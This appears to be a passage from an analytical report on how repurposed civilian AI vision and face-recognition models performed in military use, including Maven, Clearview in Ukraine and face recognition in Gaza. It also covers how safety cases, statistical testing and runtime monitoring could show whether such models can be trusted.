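A later trial gives much clearer evidence of distribution shift. Manson says that once the models had become good enough in desert conditions, the military tried them in the Philippines, where accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The background was mostly green, and the objects were different too.

Those two changes need different remedies. More images of familiar trucks in front of trees might fix the background problem, but they wouldn't teach a model to recognise a boat that wasn't in its training data. Manson's account doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. It also describes the desert performance only as good enough, so how far accuracy fell is unclear. The model lost half its accuracy if the desert score was 60%, and two thirds if it was 90%.

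After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the models had to work in another new place and season, and to identify large numbers of Russian tanks. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models had trouble recognising objects in snow and often failed to recognise tanks at all.

The models also couldn't tell when a tank had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing the damage from a strike. To learn this, a model needs a label for destroyed tanks and examples of them, so adding pictures of snow wouldn't have been enough. If 30 of the 50 tanks in a field are wrecks, a model that finds all 50 and labels each a tank has made no detection errors by the usual scoring, but its user would think the enemy had 50 working tanks there instead of 20.

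Some of the trouble came from the network, not the vision model. In an interview on the American radio programme Fresh Air (2026), Manson describes eight-second delays because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times and sometimes lost packets on the way. An officer who saw a tank appear late, or not at all, could easily have blamed the model.

The Americans responded by collecting new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv, and asking their suppliers to retrain the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson names Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among those suppliers. The scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

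This recovery is the best wartime evidence that in-domain data works. It agrees with the infrared tests by Eker and colleagues, in which real images from the new places helped more than any substitute. But Manson doesn't say how high the scores rose, and the column was an unusually easy scene to learn from. The images showed a lot of Russian armour on an open road, probably with few tanks under trees and few civilian vehicles among them. A model could do well on similar images and still struggle a month later, when the snow had melted and the crews had learned to hide.

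According to Kraus, by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. On some days it shared 70 that Maven had helped to find, and on its busiest day it shared 267. These numbers show that soldiers found the system useful, but they don't measure its accuracy, because human analysts and other intelligence contributed to them and they don't show how many targets Maven missed or how many of the locations were wrong.

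None of this is a clean test of a civilian-trained model. Maven's suppliers may have started from networks trained on civilian photographs, but much of the later training data was military drone video from the Middle East. The drops in performance in the Philippines and Ukraine therefore came from a shift between theatres. They suggest that training on military images offers limited protection when the landscape, weather and vehicles change. They don't show how a detector trained only on COCO, or CLIP without fine-tuning, would have scored on the same footage. Probably neither would have done well, but that is a guess based on the controlled tests.

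A later project shows that a large collection of the right images isn't always enough. In 2023 the US military began a major effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, a splash of seawater on the lens can make the model lose track of a ship. Adding lenses might help such a boat more than adding training images.

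The move from satellite images to drones also caused problems. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on these drones had not been successful, partly because the software was hard to fit onto many different commercial craft, and partly because suppliers delivered late or preferred their own models. The demonstration to Caine showed that the model could recognise a destroyer at least some of the time. A test would also have to measure how often it confused a destroyer with a ferry or a coastguard ship.

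### Soldiers at 84%, Maven at 60%

The most widely quoted numbers for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and other outlets retell them differently. Chris York (2024) writes in the Kyiv Independent that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60% and falls to 30% in snow. Air Force Times describes 60% and 84% as the overall accuracy for "objects", and says that Maven's rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

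York's narrower wording is safer to rely on than the broader version, since retelling tends to broaden a claim. A tank is large and has a distinctive shape, so a model might identify tanks 60% of the time and do far worse on mortars or people. Snow on the ground also differs from fog, which hides detail from both the model and the analyst.

The figures almost certainly come from a task harder than a yes-or-no question, such as finding the tank in a large image or choosing among many types. Guessing between "tank" and "not a tank" would score 50% on a balanced test, which is above the reported 10 to 30%. Neither retelling includes a description of the task.

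The comparison with people is even weaker. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff found it hard to judge whether the models were better or worse than humans, partly because they had no human baseline. One evidently existed for tanks by 2024, but York and Air Force Times don't report whether the soldiers and the model received the same images, how long the soldiers had to view each one, or how well they did in snow. If soldiers also drop to 50% in a snowstorm, the model's 30% is not as poor as it seems next to 84%.

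AI was apparently worse than humans at identifying tanks in 2024, although one member of the Maven team, arguing that AI could prevent attacks on friendly forces, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

A better argument from Maven's supporters is that people can't look at every image. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over a set of images, and analysts have time to look at a tenth of them. If they spot 84% of the tanks in those images, they find 84. A model that searches all the images and detects 60% of the tanks finds 600. If half of the boxes it draws are wrong, the analysts have 1,200 boxes to check, which is probably much less work than searching the rest of the images. A model that is worse than a person on every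 image can therefore still be useful for searching, provided someone checks what it finds and nobody assumes that an area without boxes is empty.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) provides some evidence on Maven that doesn't depend on Manson. Probasco interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and their contractors, and her team watched one of the corps's exercises in 2023. Soldiers said that a model's performance had fallen as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. The corps and its suppliers followed a 90-day cycle of development and testing, so they could make such corrections quickly. Operators also switched models off when they noticed accuracy had dropped.

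That is how a sensible user should behave, but it depends on the user noticing the errors. Operators are likely to catch a rise in false alarms much sooner than a rise in misses, because a false box is visible on the screen, while a missed tank usually goes unnoticed unless somebody finds it by other means. They also need time to look. One officer told Manson he agreed with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." If officers approve detections at that pace, a high approval rate is weak evidence that the detections are right.

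Measured error rates probably exist. Probasco reports that the programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, and sometimes gave several suppliers the same computer vision task to compare their approaches. Some results may be secret for good reason, since an enemy could exploit the knowledge that snow halves the model's accuracy. As a result, outsiders hear about dramatic failures and successful demonstrations, but little about ordinary performance.

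The published numbers are also getting old. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, and newer vision models are very likely better than those that failed in the snow in 2022. But the achievement CSIS highlights from those exercises is a gain in productivity, with about 20 people matching the output of a targeting cell that once had more than 2,000 staff. A faster targeting cell can also pass on wrong detections faster.

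### The Air Force test

The best-known example of a model that was confidently wrong comes from an experimental US Air Force programme. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described it in 2021, and Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. Its accuracy fell to about 25% when it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above.

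The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show which of them mattered most. The angle alone might have been enough to cause the drop in accuracy, since changing the viewing angle also sharply reduced accuracy in Shaya's radar experiments.

Simpson said that the model "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". This could mean that its average confidence was 0.9, about 65 percentage points above its accuracy of about 25 percent. It could also mean that the model assigned high confidence to 90 answers out of 100. Since only about 25 of the 100 were right, at least about 65 of those 90 must have been wrong. On either reading, the confidence scores did not show operators that the model was failing.

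Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The right data can be hard to get because an army may have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from other angles. It also can't go out and photograph Russian missile launchers from every side, the way developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians.

Simpson's 25% described an experimental programme that received data from a new sensor. Air Force Times later called it accuracy "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a battlefield result. Simpson didn't say how many images were involved, and both the 25% and the 90% are round figures from a speech. They are good evidence that a large calibration failure happened once in a military programme, but they don't establish how often such failures happen or how a current model would behave.

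### Drones and footage from Ukraine

Aero Center, a Ukrainian company, builds semi-autonomous drones for the front. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged.

Matviyuk wants drones to rely less on human operators, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the software can do. This makes his admission more credible than a company's boast. But it is only one sentence, and he doesn't say which targets it covers. A failure to "capture" a target may mean that the software didn't detect the vehicle, or that it didn't lock onto a vehicle the operator could see. He also doesn't say how often the software locked onto something that wasn't a target.

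His explanation agrees with the camouflage tests by Stein and colleagues, but his figure can't be compared with theirs. They measured how well a detector identified vehicle types in close-up photographs, while Aero Center's drones have to find vehicles from the air at the front. By his account, the same product can look poor on a static front and good in an offensive. A buyer who sees only a trial against vehicles in the open would get the more flattering result.

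Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk's reason was to protect civilians. The operator can catch some false alarms, but human review doesn't help when neither the software nor the operator has noticed a camouflaged vehicle.

Ukraine's drone footage could help to close the gap between civilian training data and battlefield conditions. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. It includes more damaged vehicles, improvised cages and real attempts to hide than any civilian dataset or peacetime trial could.

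Most developers need labeled video to train a detector, and the easiest labels to get come from what the drone crews did. If a crew attacked a vehicle, the video shows roughly where the vehicle was. But a vehicle that no one noticed gets no label and counts as background in training, so the model learns to ignore the kinds of vehicles that people miss.

Testing on the same footage would hide this problem. Suppose crews notice 70% of the vehicles they fly over, and a model finds 90% of those and none of the others. It would score 90% against the crews' labels but find only 63% of the vehicles actually there. To measure the difference, evaluators would need to establish what was there, for example by checking the area later from the ground or comparing the video with images from another sensor.

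Battlefield footage also goes out of date. Pictures from the first winter of the war show few of the cages, nets and painted stripes that crews have added since. An ally that trained a model on Ukrainian data would start from a better position than Maven did in 2022, at least for identifying Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields, but it might lose that advantage in the Philippines.

### Naming the dead in Ukraine

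There are even fewer recorded measurements for face recognition. Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI's face search in March 2022. The company told Reuters that its gallery included more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. It also said that its software made it easier to identify the dead than matching fingerprints did, even when the face was damaged.

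Drew Harwell reported in the Washington Post that by mid-April 2022, Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. Ukraine's IT Army, a volunteer hacking force, said it had used the identifications to tell the families of 582 Russians that their relatives were dead. In some cases it sent them photographs of the bodies.

The number of families contacted was about 7% of the number of searches, but this ratio doesn't measure how often the searches succeeded. Officials may have searched for the same man several times with different photographs, some of the men were alive, and a correct name doesn't lead to contact if the family can't be found. Contacting a family also doesn't prove that the name was right. Neither Clearview nor Ukraine has published an error rate for these searches. Calculating one would require comparing the names with DNA, documents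 or some other independent identification.

The NIST results for Clearview's algorithm come from border photographs of living people, so they can't confirm the company's claim about damaged faces. The claim may be true of some injuries, but checking it would require a test that sorts the results by type of injury and time since death.

The way an operator uses the search can matter as much as the algorithm. Suppose officials search for 1,000 dead soldiers, of whom 600 have a photograph in the gallery, and the system ranks the right person first for 480 of the 600. If the operator always accepts the top result, the search produces 480 correct names and 520 wrong ones. A strict threshold that rejected 80 of the correct names and all but 10 of the wrong ones would reduce the number of wrongly notified families from 520 to 10, but would also leave 80 more of the dead unidentified.

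Including VKontakte photographs in the gallery reduces one kind of shift. A search can succeed only if the person is in the gallery, and a collection of American or British faces would contain few Russian conscripts. Adding VKontakte photographs makes a correct match possible for a much larger share of searches. The pictures may also be recent and show the man in ordinary light, perhaps even in uniform, which should make them easier to match than an old passport photograph.

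Adding photographs to a gallery leaves the other shifts in place. It doesn't retrain the network that turns faces into vectors, so if that network confuses young Russian men with one another, it will continue to do so. The face in the search image may still be burned, swollen, covered in dirt or photographed from an odd angle, while the people in the gallery were all photographed alive.

A huge gallery also makes false matches more likely. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search through two billion images would return about 2,000 false matches on average. Such a search needs a far stricter threshold than a watch list does, and a damaged face is the least likely to pass it. If the soldier's unit is known, restricting the search to its members would help a great deal.

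A wrong identification can also be hard to detect afterwards, because a family's silence does not mean the name was right. A family that has lost contact with a son at the front may believe the message, and a relative who sees that the body is someone else's has no obvious place to report the mistake.

### Face recognition in Gaza

Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that Israel had set up a face recognition programme in Gaza. The programme searches for living people, and a false match can lead to an arrest. According to The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*, which summarises the report, the military used software from Corsight, an Israeli company, together with Google Photos, a consumer service for organising pictures. An anonymous Israeli official said Google Photos worked better than the alternatives.

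Google replied that the service groups similar faces so that users can label people they know, and that it doesn't provide identities for unknown people. Both statements can be true even if an army uses the service to identify people. If the army uploads photographs of people it has already named, the service can group a new picture with those of a named person whose face is similar.

This is a purer case of repurposing than Maven, since a civilian product went into military use apparently without any new training. A family album contains perhaps a few dozen people who appear repeatedly, and a mistake only misfiles a picture. A search for fighters in Gaza involves many strangers, most of whom are not on any list, so a much larger share of the service's matches could be wrong even if it is as accurate on each pair of faces as it is on family photos.

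The official's preference for Google Photos is weak evidence of its accuracy. An officer sees the matches a system returns and may remember the ones that led to a suspect. A system with a looser threshold returns more matches, both correct and false, so it can seem better just because it finds somebody more often.

Officers also told Frenkel that Corsight's software had trouble with grainy footage and obscured faces, and that the programme at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. These accounts are valuable because they come from people with inside knowledge of the programme. However, they are anonymous and do not include the number of wrong flags or of people scanned. Some officers spoke because they objected to the programme, which may have influenced which cases they mentioned.

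Corsight did better in the British laboratory test described earlier, but that test differs from a checkpoint in Gaza in the cameras, the people, the watch list and perhaps the software version. Its results therefore don't contradict these accounts or show how well the system works in Gaza. Equal error rates between groups also wouldn't make the system reliable if poor footage made the rate high for everyone.

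The best-known individual case is that of Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet whom Israeli soldiers detained and beat after face recognition picked him out. They later released him without charge, and he says soldiers told him his arrest had been a mistake.

His case shows that the programme could lead Israel to detain someone it then chose not to charge, but it doesn't show where the error occurred. The software may have matched his face to a photograph of another man, or it may have correctly recognised him from a list on which he didn't belong. A better face recognition model would make the first error less likely, but it would also identify wrongly listed people more reliably. The Intercept writes that the wider search for Hamas members caught up thousands of Gaza residents, many of them arrested with little or no evidence, a problem that better software wouldn't fix.

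### The school in Minab

The same distinction applies to the strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. A Tomahawk missile hit the school on the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Because the US used the Maven Smart System in the campaign, members of Congress asked whether AI had selected the school. Democracy Now! (2026) reported at the end of March that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role.

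The reports so far point to old data. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN the military had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given. When Air Force Times published its account, the members of Congress were still waiting for an official explanation.

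If that account is right, the military seems to have had the location in a database with a label that was years out of date. No vision model had to misread an image for the missile to hit the school, so the strike isn't evidence of a perception failure, such as labelling a tractor as a tank. A more accurate tank detector wouldn't have revealed the database error. Manson pointed out on Fresh Air that checking the location against an ordinary source such as Google Maps might have, if the school was marked there.

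## What evidence would justify trusting a repurposed model

Reports from wars rarely contain enough detail to show whether an army should trust a particular model, so the army has to gather evidence itself before relying on it. Benchmark scores and vendor demonstrations are the easiest evidence to get, but neither shows how well the model will work on the battlefield.

### Claim, argument and evidence

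Engineers in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already have to organise such evidence into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An assurance case has the same structure but can also support claims about other properties, such as accuracy.

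Suppose a detector found 97 of 100 tanks on a French test range, and an analyst cites this as evidence that it will find at least 90% of tanks in eastern Ukraine. The analyst also has to show that the places, vehicles and cameras are alike in every way that affects the detector. Otherwise, the claim about Ukraine could be false even if the count from the French range is correct.

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes a small set of steps that recur in real safety cases. Two of them are decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Substitution deserves the most suspicion with a repurposed model, because the model's test images may not be equivalent to battlefield images.

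AMLAS, developed by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Its six stages cover the scope of the claim, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that the full process yields 34 pieces of evidence. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) builds a similar argument for a car's object detector under an automotive standard, but neither system has to deal with an opponent who wants it to fail.

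Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply the method to a stop-sign detector. They start from the requirement that the car stop in time without braking hard, and derive three limits from it. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

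They then translate all three limits into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This looks like the weakest step in the example. Many mixtures of misses and false alarms produce the same score, so someone would still have to show that 0.90 guarantees that each limit is met, as Paterson and colleagues acknowledge. The 2021 guidance warns against relying too much on one measure. A military case would do better to keep misses and false alarms separate throughout.

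### A case for one narrow claim

Take an army that has fine-tuned a civilian detector and wants to use it on a reconnaissance drone, with an analyst checking everything it flags. A claim narrow enough to test might be:

*Version 3 of the detector, running on this drone with its daylight camera, misses at most 5% of military vehicles and wrongly flags at most 1% of civilian ones, over farmland in one named region in summer, at 200 to 1,000 metres, when no more than half of the vehicle is hidden.*

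The claim doesn't cover winter, thermal cameras or forests, so the case would give no reason to trust the detector in those conditions. The table breaks the claim into parts.

| What the case must show | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The limits suit the use | Review by analysts and commanders, simulated missions | The limits ignore how rare military vehicles are |
| The data match the conditions | Records of where, when and how crews filmed, with counts for each condition | There is no footage of nets at long range |
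| The labels are right | Checks on the ground | Labels cover only the vehicles that crews noticed |
| The detector meets the limits | Tests on footage the developers have never had | Thousands of frames come from a few videos |
| The drone runs the same detector | The same tests, repeated on the drone's computer | Shrinking the model to fit changes its answers |
| Operators will know when conditions change | Monitoring, tested with deliberate changes | The warning comes too late or too often |

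The limits on a detector's error rates must depend on how it will be used. Suppose the limits require it to find at least 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag at most 1% of civilian ones. On a road with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, a detector that just meets both limits raises 19 correct flags and about 10 false ones. An analyst can check 29 flags with some care, but if a weapon attacked every flagged vehicle, about one in three of those it hit would be civilian. The same test results could therefore justify using the detector to assist an analyst and rule out using it to trigger attacks.

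The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses a chemical weapons detector as an example of badly set limits. If the contract rewards only the detection of attacks, training will increase false alarms, perhaps until soldiers can't use the device. The guidebook advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and what their contract pays for.

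The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Complete coverage quickly becomes unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues count 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, but developers must identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

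Label accuracy can matter as much as the choice of model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Labels for camouflaged vehicles, which even soldiers may miss in an image, probably need at least as much care.

AMLAS separates the people who build the model from those who test it. The testers collect their own images, look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep the images from the developers, who could otherwise fix the failures in the test set without fixing the general weakness behind them. The test images should include a higher proportion of hard cases than ordinary use would, so the overall score doesn't estimate accuracy in the field. An army needs a representative sample to estimate that accuracy, and it also needs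 separate results for the hard cases.

### What a foundation model takes away

Under AMLAS, confidence in a model comes partly from how the developers built it. They record where the data came from, why they chose this type of model and how they trained it. An army that downloads a foundation model has much less of this evidence.

The method allows reuse. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, arguing that a car's cameras record similar scenes. That argument works because somebody knows what the truck's cameras recorded. Nobody can inspect the 400 million images used to train CLIP in the same way. Looking at each image for one second would take a person more than 12 years without sleep. The developers of many newer models don't disclose their training data at all.

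The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, expects testers to have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and tells them to help write this access into contracts. An army can demand that from a supplier that trained its own model, but not from one that downloaded the model from someone else. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) says that many test methods from AI research don't suit US defence programmes because the developers and the government work in separate organisations. A foundation model adds a third organisation, the model's original developer, which often has no contract with either.

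Tests are also less reliable when a model's training data are undisclosed, because the model may have trained on some of the test images. If it trained on a captioned photograph of a T-90, it may identify the tank in that photograph from memory. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the test images it trained on and 70% of new ones. If it trained on 30% of the test images, it scores 77.5%. The extra 7.5 points would not carry over to new images from the front, and evaluators could not detect the inflation from the score alone.

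The manual requires an independent test set that has no image in common with the training data. If the training set is unknown, nobody can check this by searching for copies. The army therefore needs footage that was never public, like the STORE videos, and has to keep it off the servers of any company that might train on it. Even new footage isn't fully independent if it shows scenes that also appear in the training data. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), a study of tank detection from drones, used 508 real training images from public collections. Most show the war in Ukraine, often in the same region and period. Training data collected from the web may well include other pictures of the same fields and vehicles.

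A company can change a model hosted on its own servers without changing the model's name, so earlier test results may describe a different model from the one in use. A fixed copy of the weights easily solves this problem, if the army can hold one. Otherwise, the army can't be sure that the model called "version 3" is still the one that was tested.

Civilian benchmark scores are useful for choosing which models to test, but they aren't evidence that a repurposed model can be trusted for battlefield identification. RT-DETR scored 72.7 on COCO but 29.3 on the STORE footage, so its COCO score was a poor guide to its performance there.

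A foundation model may well be much better than one that an army trains from scratch. But there is so little evidence about how it was built that the case for trusting it rests almost entirely on testing its outputs, which requires many tests.

### How many tests are enough

If a detector fails on a share p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is

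(1 − p)ⁿ.

A detector that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. So if a detector does pass all 300, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. For n independent trials with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The army would need about 473 trials with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1%. A test on 59 military vehicles with none missed would be enough to support the 5% limit on misses in the worked claim. But a detector with a true miss rate of 3%, which is within that limit, would pass this test only 17% of the time. Small tests therefore reject many good detectors, and an army under pressure may lower the standard when it should enlarge the test.

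These limits apply to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose an army wants to use the detector in three seasons, with two sensors, at three ranges, and on both concealed and open vehicles, which makes 36 combinations. Three hundred trials spread evenly over them give about eight each, and eight trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in that combination is below 31%. A detector could fail on 18% of concealed vehicles in winter at long range and still have an overall failure rate of 1%.

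Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% in every combination takes 36 × 300 = 10,800 trials, all without a failure. Even then, each of the 36 conclusions has a 5% risk of being wrong. The army needs about 655 failure-free trials per combination, or 23,580 altogether, to be 95% confident in all 36 conclusions at once.

No army will run that many field trials for each model. The Department of Defense guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The department's manual suggests combinatorial testing, which covers the interactions between conditions. In the example, nine well-chosen combinations cover every pair of conditions, such as winter with a thermal camera, so the trials fall from 10,800 to 2,700. The smaller set is sufficient only if no serious failure requires three conditions at once. Nets, snow and long range together might cause such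 a failure, so testers should add any combination that soldiers have reason to worry about.

Evaluators can also reduce the testing needed by accepting a looser limit on the error rate where errors do less harm, or by not claiming that the model works under every combination of conditions. For example, a detector with good evidence for summer and none for winter is still useful in summer.

Synthetic images could increase the number of test images, and the manual allows them in independent test sets, but they are much easier to justify for training than for testing. In *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, training on a mix of synthetic images and real photographs improved a tank detector by roughly 10%. However, some of the generated tanks had no main gun, and the smoke that partly hides real tanks was hard to reproduce. The study sensibly tested its detectors on real images only.

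### Frames are not trials

The arithmetic assumes independent trials, but consecutive video frames are not independent. If a branch hides a tank's turret in one frame, it usually hides it in the next, so a detector that fails on the first frame will probably fail on the second too.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each video has m frames and ρ measures how alike the results within a video are, from 0 to 1, then N frames are worth about

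N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The STORE selection has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, or about 41 per video. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 660 trials. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 156. If every frame in a video gives the same result, they are worth 80, and even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 3.7%.

Liezenga and colleagues' aerial data is smaller still, with 654 frames from 13 videos at one site. In the worst case, where each video counts as a single observation, a perfect score would leave room for a failure rate of 21%. Even 13 may overstate the number of independent observations, since the same few vehicles appear in many of the videos.

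STORE is among the best publicly described military test sets, and the STORE paper uses it to compare detectors, not to certify one. The numbers show how far a good research dataset falls short of what certification would require. Closing that gap would require filming more vehicles in more places on more days, because extracting more frames from the same videos adds almost nothing.

### Why every fine-tuning needs a new test

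Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so results from before fine-tuning were measured on a different model. It can also affect performance in conditions that the developers weren't trying to improve. Fine-tuning on civilian drone images made the STORE detectors better on images taken from the air but worse on images taken from the ground. Full fine-tuning on thermal images lowered YOLO-World's COCO score from 51.9 to 0.1.

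According to the manual, training involves chance, so several runs on the same data can produce different models. The order of the data can matter too. In the tank study, training on synthetic images helped when it came before training on real ones, but brought no significant improvement when it came after.

An army that adds winter images to its summer detector's training data has to test the new version in both winter and summer, and the summer test is easier to forget. It can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same archived footage and examining only the cases where they differ. If the new version fixes 40 errors in 1,000 encounters and introduces 15, it makes fewer errors overall, but the army may still prefer the old version if 12 of the new errors are buses flagged as military vehicles.

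Most of the cost of testing with an archive is the one-time expense of filming and labelling the footage, since running it through a computer is cheap. But the archive becomes less useful as the opponent changes its camouflage and developers learn a little more about the hidden images from each result. Testing more versions of a detector also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A detector with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If an army tries ten such versions on separate sets of trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The manual says the independent test set should grow over time, which helps with both problems.

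Rapid updates are harder to justify than they may seem, because 10,800 fresh trials in Maven's 90-day cycle would mean 120 a day. An army will have to reuse most of its footage, collect new trials where the war has changed, and accept that its confidence in each version is lower than the archive's size suggests.

### Checks while the model is running

Since testing can't cover everything, a deployed system also needs some way to detect when it is outside its operating conditions. Some checks are simple and reliable. For example, software can warn the operator when the drone's height, its camera or the date falls outside the claim. But these checks can't detect a new kind of net.

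Other methods look for unfamiliar images using the model's confidence, or the distance between an image's feature vector and those of the training images. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, tried a version of this on text. They plotted the vectors that six language models produced for two collections of tweets gathered in different ways, and five of the models clearly separated the collections. This is encouraging because the models had no training for the task. But they call the method ad hoc, and they already knew which collection each tweet came from, while an operator has to decide about one image at a time without such labels.

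Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. A blurred picture of a familiar tank can also lower a model's confidence more than a sharp picture of an unknown vehicle. Measuring the distance between a network's feature vectors has a similar flaw, since the network may have learned to ignore whatever makes the new vehicle different. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

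How often such checks miss a shift depends on the kind of shift, so there is no general figure. A check that catches every thermal image sent to a colour model may miss most vehicles under a new type of camouflage net. An army would have to measure the miss rate on examples of each change it is worried about, which it can't do for changes it hasn't thought of.

Even a good check for unfamiliar images produces many false warnings if such images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a check that flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones will produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, and miss ten unfamiliar images. Operators may well start to ignore it. Checking whole batches works better for a gradual change such as the arrival of snow, because small differences add up over hundreds of images, but it won't help with a single decoy.

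A system can also abstain by passing uncertain cases to a person. This works when the model's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. It fails in cases like the Air Force test, where the model was about 90% confident and 25% accurate, because most of the wrong answers stay above the confidence threshold. The assurance case also has to count abstentions, because a detector that abstains on every vehicle under a net makes no errors on those vehicles but identifies none of them.

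Recalibration adjusts the confidence scores to match how often the model is right. It needs labelled images from the new conditions, though fewer than retraining does. About 140 independent boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are enough to check their accuracy to within five percentage points. The usual methods rescale the scores without changing their order, so they can make the scores better reflect the model's error rate but can't recover a tank the model has missed.

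### Why the truth is scarce in war

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring compares the system's performance with its requirements while it runs, and offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves still make sense. They mention that clinical use of a prostate cancer system revealed a danger nobody had listed beforehand, which was that the system could classify a sample correctly while marking too little of the diseased tissue on the map it gave the doctor.

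Unlike a hospital, which eventually learns which patients had cancer, an army often never learns what was in the field. The vehicle may be behind enemy lines, a strike may leave nothing recognisable, or a convincing decoy may be recorded as a destroyed launcher. Ground truth is scarcest for missed vehicles, which usually leave no trace in the data.

One partial remedy is to have analysts search a random sample of the images in which the detector found nothing, but this takes a lot of work. If one such image in 200 contains a missed vehicle, a search of 300 images will find 1.5 on average, but 22% of the time it will find none, even if the analysts never overlook anything.

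The manual requires testers to support automatic alerts, a return to an earlier version, and timely detection of data drift. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a time limit for detecting drift. Paterson and colleagues list monitoring among the open questions for their method. For now, a warning from a run-time check is a good reason to stop using a model, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the model is working.

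### Human review as a safeguard

Many armies and companies rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. How much this helps depends on whether the person's errors are independent of the model's. If 10% of the model's flags are wrong and an analyst rejects 80% of those, the wrong flags that get through make up 2% of all flags. If the blur that misled the model also misleads the analyst, who then rejects only 20% of the wrong flags, that share rises to 8%.

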